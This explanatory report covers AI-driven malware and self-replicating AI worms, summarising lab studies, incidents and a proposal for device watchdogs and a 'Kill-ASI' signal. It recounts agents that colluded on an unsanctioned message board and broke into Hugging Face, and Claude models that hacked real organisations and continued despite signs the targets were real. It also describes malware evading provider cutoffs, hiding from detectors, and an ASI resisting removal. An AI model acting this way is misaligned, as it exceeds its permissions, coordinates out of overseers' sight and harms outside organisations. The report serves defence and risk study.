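# Securing networked devices against AI-driven malware: hardware and software defences, and the time needed to deploy them

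## Networked devices, malware and what AI changes

A network-capable device is anything with a processor and a network connection, such as a data-centre server, a phone, a home router or a light bulb. These devices run software and accept data from other machines, so an outsider who finds a flaw in one can sometimes make it run software that its owner never chose. Malware is software written to exploit such flaws in order to steal data, extort money, destroy files or use the machine to attack others. Device security aims to make devices harder to take over, harder to spread malware from and easier to clean. It has become more urgent because AI systems can now find flaws in software, write an attack for each target and copy themselves between machines.

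### The layers of a device and the steps of an attack

Every device has a processor, which carries out whatever instructions reach it. The layer above is the firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and then hands control to an operating system such as Windows, Linux or Android. The operating system allocates memory and storage and controls what each program may do. Applications run on top of it. Some programs are network services, which wait for messages from other machines, such as a file-sharing service in an office or the settings page of a home router. Embedded devices, which are built for one job around a small computer, have the same layers on a smaller scale. The maker of a router, camera or TV box usually supplies its firmware and operating system as a single package that the owner cannot inspect.

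Defences in one layer can fail against malware in a layer below. An antivirus program gets all its information from the operating system, so malware that controls the operating system can hide from it. Malware in the firmware can survive even if the owner wipes the disk and reinstalls all the software above it.

An attack usually moves up through these layers in steps. The attacker first gets some instructions to run on the device, through a flaw in a network service, a stolen or factory-set password, or a user who opens the wrong attachment. Those instructions often run with few rights, so the malware next seeks higher privileges. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) ranks the privilege levels from a sandboxed application, which the operating system isolates from the rest of the device, through an ordinary user and an administrator up to the system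 itself. The malware then arranges to start again after a reboot, which is called persistence, and finally spreads to other machines. Some malware skips persistence and lives only in memory, so it disappears when the device restarts, but the flaw that let it in remains.

A vulnerability is a fault in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what they are not authorised to do. An exploit is the code or sequence of actions that makes use of it. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it require different skills. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. It protects only the devices that install it, so a device remains vulnerable until the maker has written the patch and the owner has applied it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists.

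A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. Some attackers use worms to build a botnet, a network of captured machines that one controller can use to send spam or flood a website with traffic until it fails. The Conficker worm of 2008 assembled a botnet of about 10 million machines, but its makers never used it for a major attack, apparently because they feared prosecution.

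### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two best-known modern worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared in 2017 and relied on EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. Analysts at the US National Security Agency had spent nearly a year developing the exploit, and the agency used it in secret for at least five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. WannaCry, which came from North Korea, followed in May, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. NotPetya, a Russian attack aimed at Ukraine, came in June. Its ransom demand was fake, because victims could not recover their files.

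EternalBlue was unusually powerful because it combined the first two steps of an attack. It needed no click from a user and immediately gave the attacker control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker today would probably need to chain three or four exploits to get the same result.

A patch for the flaw that both worms exploited had been available for at least a month before either struck, and EternalBlue worked only on unpatched machines. NotPetya also stole login details from infected machines and used them to spread to others, including patched ones.

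Luck limited the damage from WannaCry. Before encrypting anything, the worm tried to reach a gibberish web address, and it stopped if it got a response. The address was unregistered until about seven hours into the attack, when the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered it for a small fee. Copies of the worm that could reach the address then stopped encrypting, but encryption continued on some networks where a firewall blocked it. NotPetya was limited in a different way, because it used EternalBlue to spread only within a network, not between networks.

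Halstead and Righetti put the number of infected machines at about 230,000 for WannaCry and about 670,000 for NotPetya, extrapolating the NotPetya figure from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine. Their damage estimates are even less certain. For NotPetya they rely on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue at companies further down those firms' supply chains. Some of that revenue probably went to rivals or came back later, which would make the total too high, but the study also left out Ukraine, which had three quarters of the infections. A cruder calculation, scaled up from a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry. The lower WannaCry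 figure is scaled up from losses at English hospitals, and the upper one assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. They think either worm could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion with modest changes to its code.

These two worms were also exceptions. Of 17 major worms between 1999 and 2023 in a dataset compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, 13 came before 2005, and several of those were apparently the work of amateurs. Halstead and Righetti credit the decline to better defences, especially email filtering and routine patching. When Microsoft made patching the default in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5% to 90%. These measures worked once nearly everyone had them. Since then, the main barrier to amateurs has been the price of a strong exploit, which Halstead and Righetti put at $100,000 to $1 million for one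 that needs no click, gives high privileges and works on more than 10 million machines.

### Where AI enters

AI can make malware easier to produce without being part of it. A person asks a model to find a flaw or write code, and the result is ordinary malware. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that the group believes AI helped to develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for administering computers over the web. The evidence for AI was stylistic: the code had textbook formatting, tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. The exploit was modest compared with EternalBlue, and the attacker still needed a valid password. Google alerted the tool's maker, possibly before anyone used the exploit.

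Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of security experts and experienced forecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked respondents to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an EternalBlue-class exploit with three months' work. Under that assumption, the median estimated chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Each round had at most 21 respondents, so the direction of this change is more reliable than its size. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model brought a large jump in exploit-writing ability after the survey.

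AI-driven malware uses a model while it runs. The simplest kind sends prompts over the network to a model on someone else's servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that such programs first appeared in real attacks in the preceding year. One of them, PromptSteal, came from the Russian group APT28. It requested Windows commands from a hosted copy of the Chinese model Qwen and ran them to collect files, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. PROMPTSPY, which runs on Android phones, sends Google's Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions to tap or swipe at particular points.

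Malware of this kind relies on a company for every decision, and that company can refuse the request or close the account. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, but its makers had prepared for such action and could send infected phones new access keys without reinstalling the malware. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action and can carry on if one of them cuts it off. Providers can still stop such malware, but several may have to act, in more than one country.

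AI companies cannot cut off malware that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Captured machines that are too weak to run the model, such as cameras, send their queries to machines that can. No request reaches an AI company, so the company has no account to close and no traffic to inspect. The model's maker can stop offering the download, but existing copies will still work. Cleaning one captured machine doesn't stop the worm either, because other captured machines have their own copies of the model.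 The victims also pay for the computing, so each new infection costs the attacker almost nothing.

The need for a GPU is a constraint that defenders can use, but it may loosen as small models improve. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, relays a warning that small models could be capable of spreading across vulnerable smart devices within months.

Patching a single flaw would also not stop such a worm. WannaCry carried a fixed set of exploits, so a Windows machine with the right patch was safe from its method of spreading. The worm that Guan and colleagues built, which spread to most of the machines in an isolated test network, has no fixed set. It examines each target, chooses an attack and tries another if the first fails. It may enter one machine through an unpatched service and the next through a weak password, which no manufacturer can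 patch. Patching still helps because each repaired flaw closes a route.

### How many devices need protecting

Anyone defending against these worms therefore needs to know which measures stop an attack, or at least limit it, whatever flaw it uses. They also need to know whether those measures can reach all devices in time, even if the attack starts first.

The second question depends heavily on the number of devices. Industry analysts count the "Internet of Things" (IoT), roughly all connected devices other than phones and computers. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives 21 billion at the end of 2025, and IoT Analytics gives 21.1 billion. The *IoT connections outlook* from Ericsson, a network equipment maker, gives 22.3 billion. These totals are close, but the breakdowns differ more. Ericsson counts 4.5 billion devices on mobile phone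 networks, while Transforma Insights counts 2.4 billion, so all of these figures are best treated as approximate.

Phones add to this total. *Smartphone market* (2026), from the Swiss communications regulator ComCom, cites more than 7.4 billion smartphone contracts worldwide. The number of phones is lower, because one phone can hold two contracts. Together, the two counts come to somewhat under 30 billion devices, not including laptops, desktops and servers.

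Most IoT devices belong to consumers, who have no security staff. Transforma Insights puts the consumer share at almost 60%, while IoT Analytics counts 45% of connections as business, which implies a consumer share of about 55%. About four fifths of devices connect over short-range links such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and Zigbee, and many of those reach the internet only through a router or hub, which is therefore worth defending well. China has 35% of the connections, and North America and Europe have about a fifth each, so no single government could order a repair for much more than a third of them. The devices also differ widely in what an attacker could do with them. An electronic shelf label has little room for malware, whereas a TV box may run a full operating system around the clock.

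Software changes can be sent to a device over the network, but hardware changes generally have to wait for the next purchase, so sales figures give a minimum time for deploying them. Transforma Insights puts sales at 5 billion IoT devices in 2025 and expects the number in use to grow by 9% a year, or nearly 2 billion at first. That leaves a little over 3 billion new devices a year to replace old ones. At that rate, a protection built into every new device from tomorrow would take nearly seven years to replace the 21 billion devices already in use, even if the oldest were always replaced first.

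## What AI-driven malware has been shown to do

Whether seven years is too long to wait for new hardware depends on what AI-driven malware can already do. Three research teams tested this in 2026 by letting AI systems copy themselves across closed laboratory networks. There is less evidence from real networks, and most of it comes from malware that queries a remote model and from AI agents that broke into outside systems during security tests.

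### A worm that writes its own attacks

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow published the most thorough of the laboratory tests in June 2026. They released their worm from one machine into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices and ran several versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers had planted at least one vulnerability on each machine. Some were published flaws, including the flaw that WannaCry exploited, and others were common mistakes such as default passwords and badly configured services.

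The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. The researchers gave the model no extra training. On long tasks, models of this size tend to repeat failed attempts, lose track of passwords they have found and write code with syntax errors. Guan and colleagues compensated with a harness, the conventional software around a model that gives it tools, stores its findings and supplies reference material. They think earlier evaluations underrated small models by using simpler harnesses.

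Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average, the worm correctly identified the vulnerability on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator rights on 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. The 23.1 machines are 70% of the network. Guan and colleagues report them as 73.8% of the network, but that is their share of the 31.3 machines on which the worm identified the vulnerability. The copies made further copies, for about five generations on average and seven at most.

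The worm's individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded 44% of the time. In two thirds of the failures, it chose a suitable attack but wrote faulty code for it. It spread as far as it did because other copies tried again, each with a fresh line of reasoning. Once it had taken over a machine, it installed itself there 88% of the time, using installation tools the researchers had written in advance.

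Three more machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on them, or 61%. It looked up published information about the flaws rather than discovering them itself, and for two of the three this information included working exploit instructions. A worm that is already spreading could therefore gain new attacks whenever someone publishes a flaw, possibly before most owners have installed the patch.

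The worm was slow compared with WannaCry. It took about five days to reach half of this small network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. It might spread even more slowly in practice. To run several experiments at once, the researchers served all queries from a shared pool of GPUs, so the worm never had to wait for a single overloaded chip. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine with a GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

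The network is a more serious limit, because every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and no antivirus program, active firewall or monitoring software was running. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the worm could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

### Copying a whole model to a new server

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, focused on copying the model, the step that Guan and colleagues tested least. Its May 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent given a single instruction to break into a given server and install a complete model there, along with the software to run it. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered queries.

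Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run only on company servers, so they could not copy themselves and installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. The last column leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
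| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |

If refusals count as failures, the success rate for Qwen3.5-122B drops from 19% to 7%. Excluding refusals is reasonable for judging what an attacker could do, because anyone who has an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. The tie between Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that they are equally capable, because the Qwen models could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh memory, while the GPT and Claude models did everything in one session.

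The improvement over time is clearer. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* called this rise the part that is "genuinely new". Among small models, Qwen3.5-35B never completed the task, but its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a rented server in Canada. The model broke into a server in the United States, and its copies then broke into servers in Finland and India, through a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, although the researchers had arranged in advance which server each copy would find next.

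In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one attempt and the attempts were independent, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A real worm could retry, as the one in Toronto did.

These targets were also easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, no defences, and a GPU with enough memory to run the model. The vulnerable web application contained the login details for the server it ran on, which is rare in practice. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with such a GPU.

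### Small models on cheap devices

The shortage of GPUs would matter much less if a useful model could run on ordinary household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) examined this possibility in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, written for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They split the problem into parts, and no test covered all of them.

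Part of the research tested whether cheap hardware can run a capable model. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). They divided Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, among the boxes because no single box had enough memory for it. The model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). At that speed, an answer of 500 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) would take about 21 minutes. The researchers had installed the model by hand, so the test showed that it could run on such boxes but not that it could spread between them.

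Zhou and Freeman also tested whether an AI agent can get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. Conventional malware often fails on devices its author did not plan for. An agent with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested.

The researchers tested whether an AI worm could spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They planted it on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. The only open-weight model to complete all the steps was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which is larger than the models meant for such devices. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. In the fifth it reached seven, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The report also says that the model GLM-5.2 installed was a different one, with 8 billion parameters. The test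 therefore did not show that a model small enough to fit on the devices could direct the spread.

Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. They did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Nolan reports that success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that a worm based on them might follow soon after. They expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. These are projections, and Saxton quotes the study's statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

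### The exploit bottleneck

None of these tests required a new exploit as powerful as EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), model the risk from worms that do require such an exploit, which they call an "elite exploit". They and most of the people they surveyed think an elite exploit is much harder to develop than the rest of a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

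Halstead and Righetti's model estimates how many attackers could build a destructive worm, how many of those would want to, and how much damage it would do. In their survey's scenario, AI enables many lone hackers to write an elite exploit. The model puts expected damage from the first major worm roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher in that scenario than in a world without further AI progress. They also asked their survey respondents directly about total damage from such worms in 2026, and the median answer rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They treat all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, partly because the survey was small.

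By default the comparison assumes that anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards. Halstead and Righetti do not think the world has reached that point, because when they wrote, nobody had released Claude Mythos without strong protections against misuse. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would be enough. The respondents also considered giving trusted defenders a new model four months before everyone else. The median expert and median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk, but several people doubted that four months would be long enough.

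The Toronto worm suggests that attackers depend less on elite exploits than they once did. It spread through known flaws and weak passwords, and Guan and colleagues point out that most real attacks already rely on such weaknesses rather than on new discoveries. An attacker without an elite exploit could therefore still build a worm, but it would spread much more slowly and would not reach machines whose owners have made no mistake. The slower worm would leave defenders more time, so the GovAI estimates should not be read as covering both kinds.

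### AI in real attacks and real break-ins

Malware in real attacks has so far used AI more modestly. The programs that Google Threat Intelligence Group found, such as PromptSteal and PROMPTSPY, still depend on remote models. People have also used AI agents to carry out intrusions. Guan and colleagues cite a large espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, carried out 80% to 90% of the operations. Humans intervened at only four to six important decisions per campaign.

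In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

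On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It found them among 141,006 test runs, according to its statement in Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure*. The tests came from an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and a search of roughly 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity.

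In all four cases the model was given an exercise with a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its public versions. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

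Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation, but it has since revised that account. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

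The four Claude incidents show that current models can break into working systems that nobody had prepared for them, but none of the incidents was a worm. In each run, one instance of a model worked on its assigned task for 10 to 34 hours, with no coordination between instances. The OpenAI case shows that many agents can combine their efforts without permission, although those agents too were running on the company's own computers, where it could switch them off.

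### What the sceptics dispute

Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, called Anthropic's device test "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told those programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These facts are not in dispute. Zhou and Freeman left a maintenance connection open on purpose and treat their results as an upper bound, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified. The objection about the instruction to spread is weaker, because a criminal would give the same instruction, but it does count against the idea that a model would start spreading by itself. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous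 attempts to self-replicate in its evaluations.

Easy targets also exist outside the laboratory. The Kimwolf botnet had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly off-brand TV boxes and cheap routers, according to 量子位. Claude models also broke into the systems of real organisations, but those models were much stronger than any that fits on a TV box. The sceptics' case is strongest on how well a small open-weight model does against a well-defended network, which none of the three laboratory studies measured.

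For now, the model's size limits where it can run. Few servers on the internet have a suitable GPU. The model fits on a group of 15 TV boxes but generates only 0.39 tokens a second. If a target takes 200 queries with answers of 500 tokens each, the group would need about three days to attack it. Kimwolf's two million captured devices, divided into groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies. 量子位 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, equal to only about 40 H100 data-centre GPUs, but at 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would generate only about 52,000.

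Smaller models would run faster, but they make more mistakes. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices. It then tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist. The trial lasted one evening and used a far smaller model than the three studies did, but it illustrates the kind of error that stops a long attack. Weak devices also need not run a model themselves, because they can rely on one running on a stronger captured machine, as in the Toronto worm.

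Such malware may be easy to detect because it scans networks, uses GPUs heavily and moves large files. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 GB, which would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, is only about 4 GB and would take less than half an hour. The Toronto worm left a consistent trail, including connections on unusual ports and repeated use of the same stolen passwords. Its makers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they expect that a real attacker would add some. Their network ran no detection software, so the experiment does not show how soon a defender would have noticed the worm.

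Detection would help only if someone acted quickly. Air and colleagues found that each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant in which companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Large transfers and busy GPUs are also normal in organisations that work with AI, so they are harder to use as warning signs there. In most homes, nobody monitors the network.

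## The proposal to refit every device against a hacking AI

Erland Wittkotter, a physicist and inventor who founded the ASI Safety Lab, has proposed putting separate security hardware in every network-capable device, including old ones, so that each device refuses software nobody has vouched for. Defences that depend on someone noticing an attack do little for most homes, but this hardware would work without anyone watching. He set out the plan in online posts in 2022, building on a 2021 paper he wrote with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

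### Why the first Hacker-AI could be the only one

In *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, Wittkotter describes hacking at the time as slow manual work in which people found flaws mainly by chance. Much of that work is reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. He thinks an AI could learn reverse engineering much as AI systems have learned board games, because the task has a clear goal and rules that can be written down. His argument requires only skilled people with a powerful tool, not a general or superhuman intelligence.

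A "Hacker-AI", as he defines it, can find or create flaws in any device and rewrite the software there. It can steal encryption keys and passwords without leaving traces. It can also hide from every detection tool, making it what he calls a digital ghost, and nobody can remove it. These abilities support one another. For example, it could use a stolen signing key to issue an operating system update that the device accepts as genuine, and the update could delete the Hacker-AI from the list of running programs. It could make itself permanent by installing itself in the firmware or in a hypervisor, a layer beneath the operating system.

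The hacking AI would be a strategic weapon because no one could remove it. Its owner would want to keep rivals out, and once it controlled every device, it could block both later attackers and the defenders' own tools. The owner could then disrupt any other country's supplies and government. Wittkotter expects such a program to spread around the world within minutes. He also thinks treaties cannot prevent it, because governments have too much to gain from being first.

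When he wrote, he knew of no evidence that a Hacker-AI existed, and the public hacking programs were weak. Mayhem, a program from a 2016 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had come last against human teams. The first of the four abilities looks much less speculative now that Claude and OpenAI agents have broken into working systems, but no one has demonstrated perfect hiding or permanence. The Toronto worm did not conceal itself, and it took days, not minutes, to spread.

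One reader objected that even a very strong hacking AI could not hide from everyone. Wittkotter replied that there are at most tens of thousands of different detection set-ups, so an attacker could prepare for all of them. Malware that controls the operating system could feed a detector false data, run it inside a simulation or crash the machine before it raised an alarm. This is a good answer for detectors on the infected device, but a much weaker one for a clean machine that records network traffic, because malware has to send data to spread. Wittkotter answered that outside detection could fail if ghosts were already on all devices, but this assumes that the attack has already succeeded.

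### The parts of the remedy

The plan begins with a register in which developers would record a hash of every program, library and script they publish. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. Developers would also voluntarily disclose what their software can do and which outside components it contains. Wittkotter compares this to the professional rules for doctors and lawyers. A developer who hid malicious code would leave evidence and lose their reputation, but honest mistakes would not be penalised.

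Each device would then check the hash of any file before loading it. It would accept software that a developer had registered, and unregistered software if statistics from many devices showed that the file belonged to a known product. It would refuse and report everything else. This is an allowlist, an existing technique, but Wittkotter wants it on every device and outside the operating system's control.

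The proposal requires separate hardware components, which Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) call watchdogs in *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*. They place these in the data bus, the connection between the processor and parts such as the disk. A watchdog at the disk would check programs before they reached memory. Others would control access to the user's files, which would make ransomware easier to spot, and compare network traffic with the patterns that software makers had disclosed. Another would freeze the processor for about a millisecond at unannounced times and inspect the contents of memory.

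Each watchdog would keep its instructions and its data on physically separate paths, so that data from an infected processor could never become new instructions. Malformed data could still trigger a bug in the watchdog's existing code, so that code would have to be simple enough for experts to check thoroughly. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want the designs to be open to inspection and the software to be limited to essential functions.

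The most radical part of the proposal is its treatment of encryption keys. Ordinary computers often load keys into main memory to use them, where malware with full control of the machine can copy them. Under the plan, keys would stay in hardware "key safes", and separate units would do all the encryption and decryption. Even public keys, which websites publish today, would stay hidden, and devices would refer to them only by their hashes. This would make the system deliberately incompatible with the encryption that the web now uses. Each service would also have many equivalent keys, and any one device would know only a few. If a device used a key it should never have received, this would reveal that someone had compromised the device.

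The rest of the plan depends on these keys, because a device has to download its list of approved hashes and an attacker with stolen keys could alter the list in transit. Wittkotter offers a software-only version, with the watchdogs in a hypervisor below the operating system, but concedes that an advanced Hacker-AI could defeat it by stealing keys.

He also wants several security units in each device. Many computers already have one security chip that protects cryptographic keys, but malware in control of the computer can impersonate the owner and request their use. Several small units, each with its own operating system, could monitor one another for unusual requests. If an attacker silenced one, the others could still report the change.

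Finally, all of this would run automatically. People can be deceived, bribed or blackmailed, and they react too slowly to a fast attack, so Wittkotter wants no human to know any of the secrets or take part in low-level security decisions. He says little about the risk that an automated system could wrongly block an essential program on every device before anyone could intervene.

Old devices would get watchdogs through an added cable or connector. This is plausible for a desktop computer whose disk plugs into a cable. In most phones, cameras and light bulbs, the storage is soldered to the circuit board or sits inside the same chip as the processor, so there is nowhere to insert a watchdog. The retrofit would therefore be hardest for the devices that make up most of the total, and many of them would have no watchdog until they were replaced.

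If the Toronto test machines had been equipped this way, the worm could not have run its own unregistered installation tools. It could still have logged in with a default password and used approved administration programs. An exploit can also redirect an approved program while it runs, without changing its file. The memory watchdog might catch some of these attacks, but Wittkotter overstates the protection when he treats vulnerabilities as no longer a concern. An AI model's weights are data, so a check on programs would not block them on a machine that already had approved software for running models. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy report no prototype or cost estimate, and no test that would show how much protection remains despite these gaps.

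A cheaper alternative would be to remove the flaws from the software. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI could find and patch vulnerabilities before software is released. Wittkotter had already rejected an earlier form of this idea, because complex software has so many possible interactions that nobody may ever find every flaw. He left open whether the number of flaws is finite. According to *The Dual-Use Gap*, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, concluded that the number may be finite after Claude Mythos found many bugs. If it is, there is less reason to refit every device, although repairing code does not fix default passwords.

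### A signal to remove an AI from every device

The 2021 paper goes further because it assumes a stronger opponent, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that is far more capable than humans, acts on its own and may already be on every device. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want people to be able to remove it from every device at once.

Every device would contain a receiver for a "Kill-ASI" signal, sent by worldwide radio broadcast or over the internet. The receiver would also work as a dead-man's switch, acting by itself if regular "All-OK" messages stopped arriving. The paper includes this feature because an ASI could kill or bribe the people in charge of the kill switch.

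The device would enter a safe mode, in which its owner could use it as before but the ASI could not run. Turning off the power would not be enough, because the ASI could restart from its files on the disk. The watchdogs would then delete the ASI's code and data or make them inaccessible, and keep blocking its return. The device could also act as bait for any copies that survived nearby.

A signal could also target a single ASI. To make this possible, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would confine permitted AI software to a separate virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated within the real one, and require a central registry to certify its code. ASIs that obeyed the law could keep backups in protected "shelters" and return later. The two hope that the threat of removal would then deter misbehaviour, as the threat of punishment deters people. They admit that deterrence would fail against an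 ASI that did not understand consequences, or against criminals who used one as a tool.

Every country would have to make the receiver mandatory in new devices. Owners would retrofit old devices where possible, and governments would need legal authority to destroy the rest in an emergency.

The signal adds less protection against ordinary malware than it seems to. If the watchdogs can keep an unwanted program out after the signal, they can also keep it out beforehand. In the paper's scenario, people welcome ASIs onto their devices in normal times, and the signal gives them a way to withdraw that permission. Nobody wants to give a worm permission, so the watchdogs could block it all the time.

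Later proposals for kill switches are narrower. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes procedures for quickly shutting down the development and use of a dangerous system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports on a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that cuts AI agents off from the resources they need. These are far easier to introduce, but they work only where a company controls the AI, so they would not stop a worm that carried its own open-weight model.

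### Objections to the signal

Even careful countries may need protection, because one reckless developer or criminal can release an AI that everyone else would have kept contained. One critic, replying online to a companion paper about the switch, overlooked this in arguing that a civilisation competent enough to build the system would not need it, because it would also be competent enough not to release a dangerous AI. The system would still be difficult to put into practice, however, because a signal that only some countries accepted would leave an attacker with billions of devices.

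The critic also doubted that a signal could reach every copy. A signal could not erase a disconnected hard drive or a small, forgotten solar-powered computer in a farmer's field. The essential ideas behind an ASI might even fit on a postcard. In response, the paper proposes destroying any device that cannot be retrofitted and relying on the watchdogs to keep the ASI from returning to the rest.

That answer works better against worms than against a superintelligence. A worm on a forgotten disk does no harm unless someone reconnects the disk while vulnerable machines are still within reach, so defenders do not have to find every copy. But they must equip nearly every device, because a dead-man's switch works only if the model runs on hardware that has one, as *Dead switches as AI safety tools* points out. Even after five years of replacing old IoT devices at the current rate, more than 5 billion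 unprotected ones would still be in use. A botnet as large as Kimwolf would need fewer than one in 2,000 of them.

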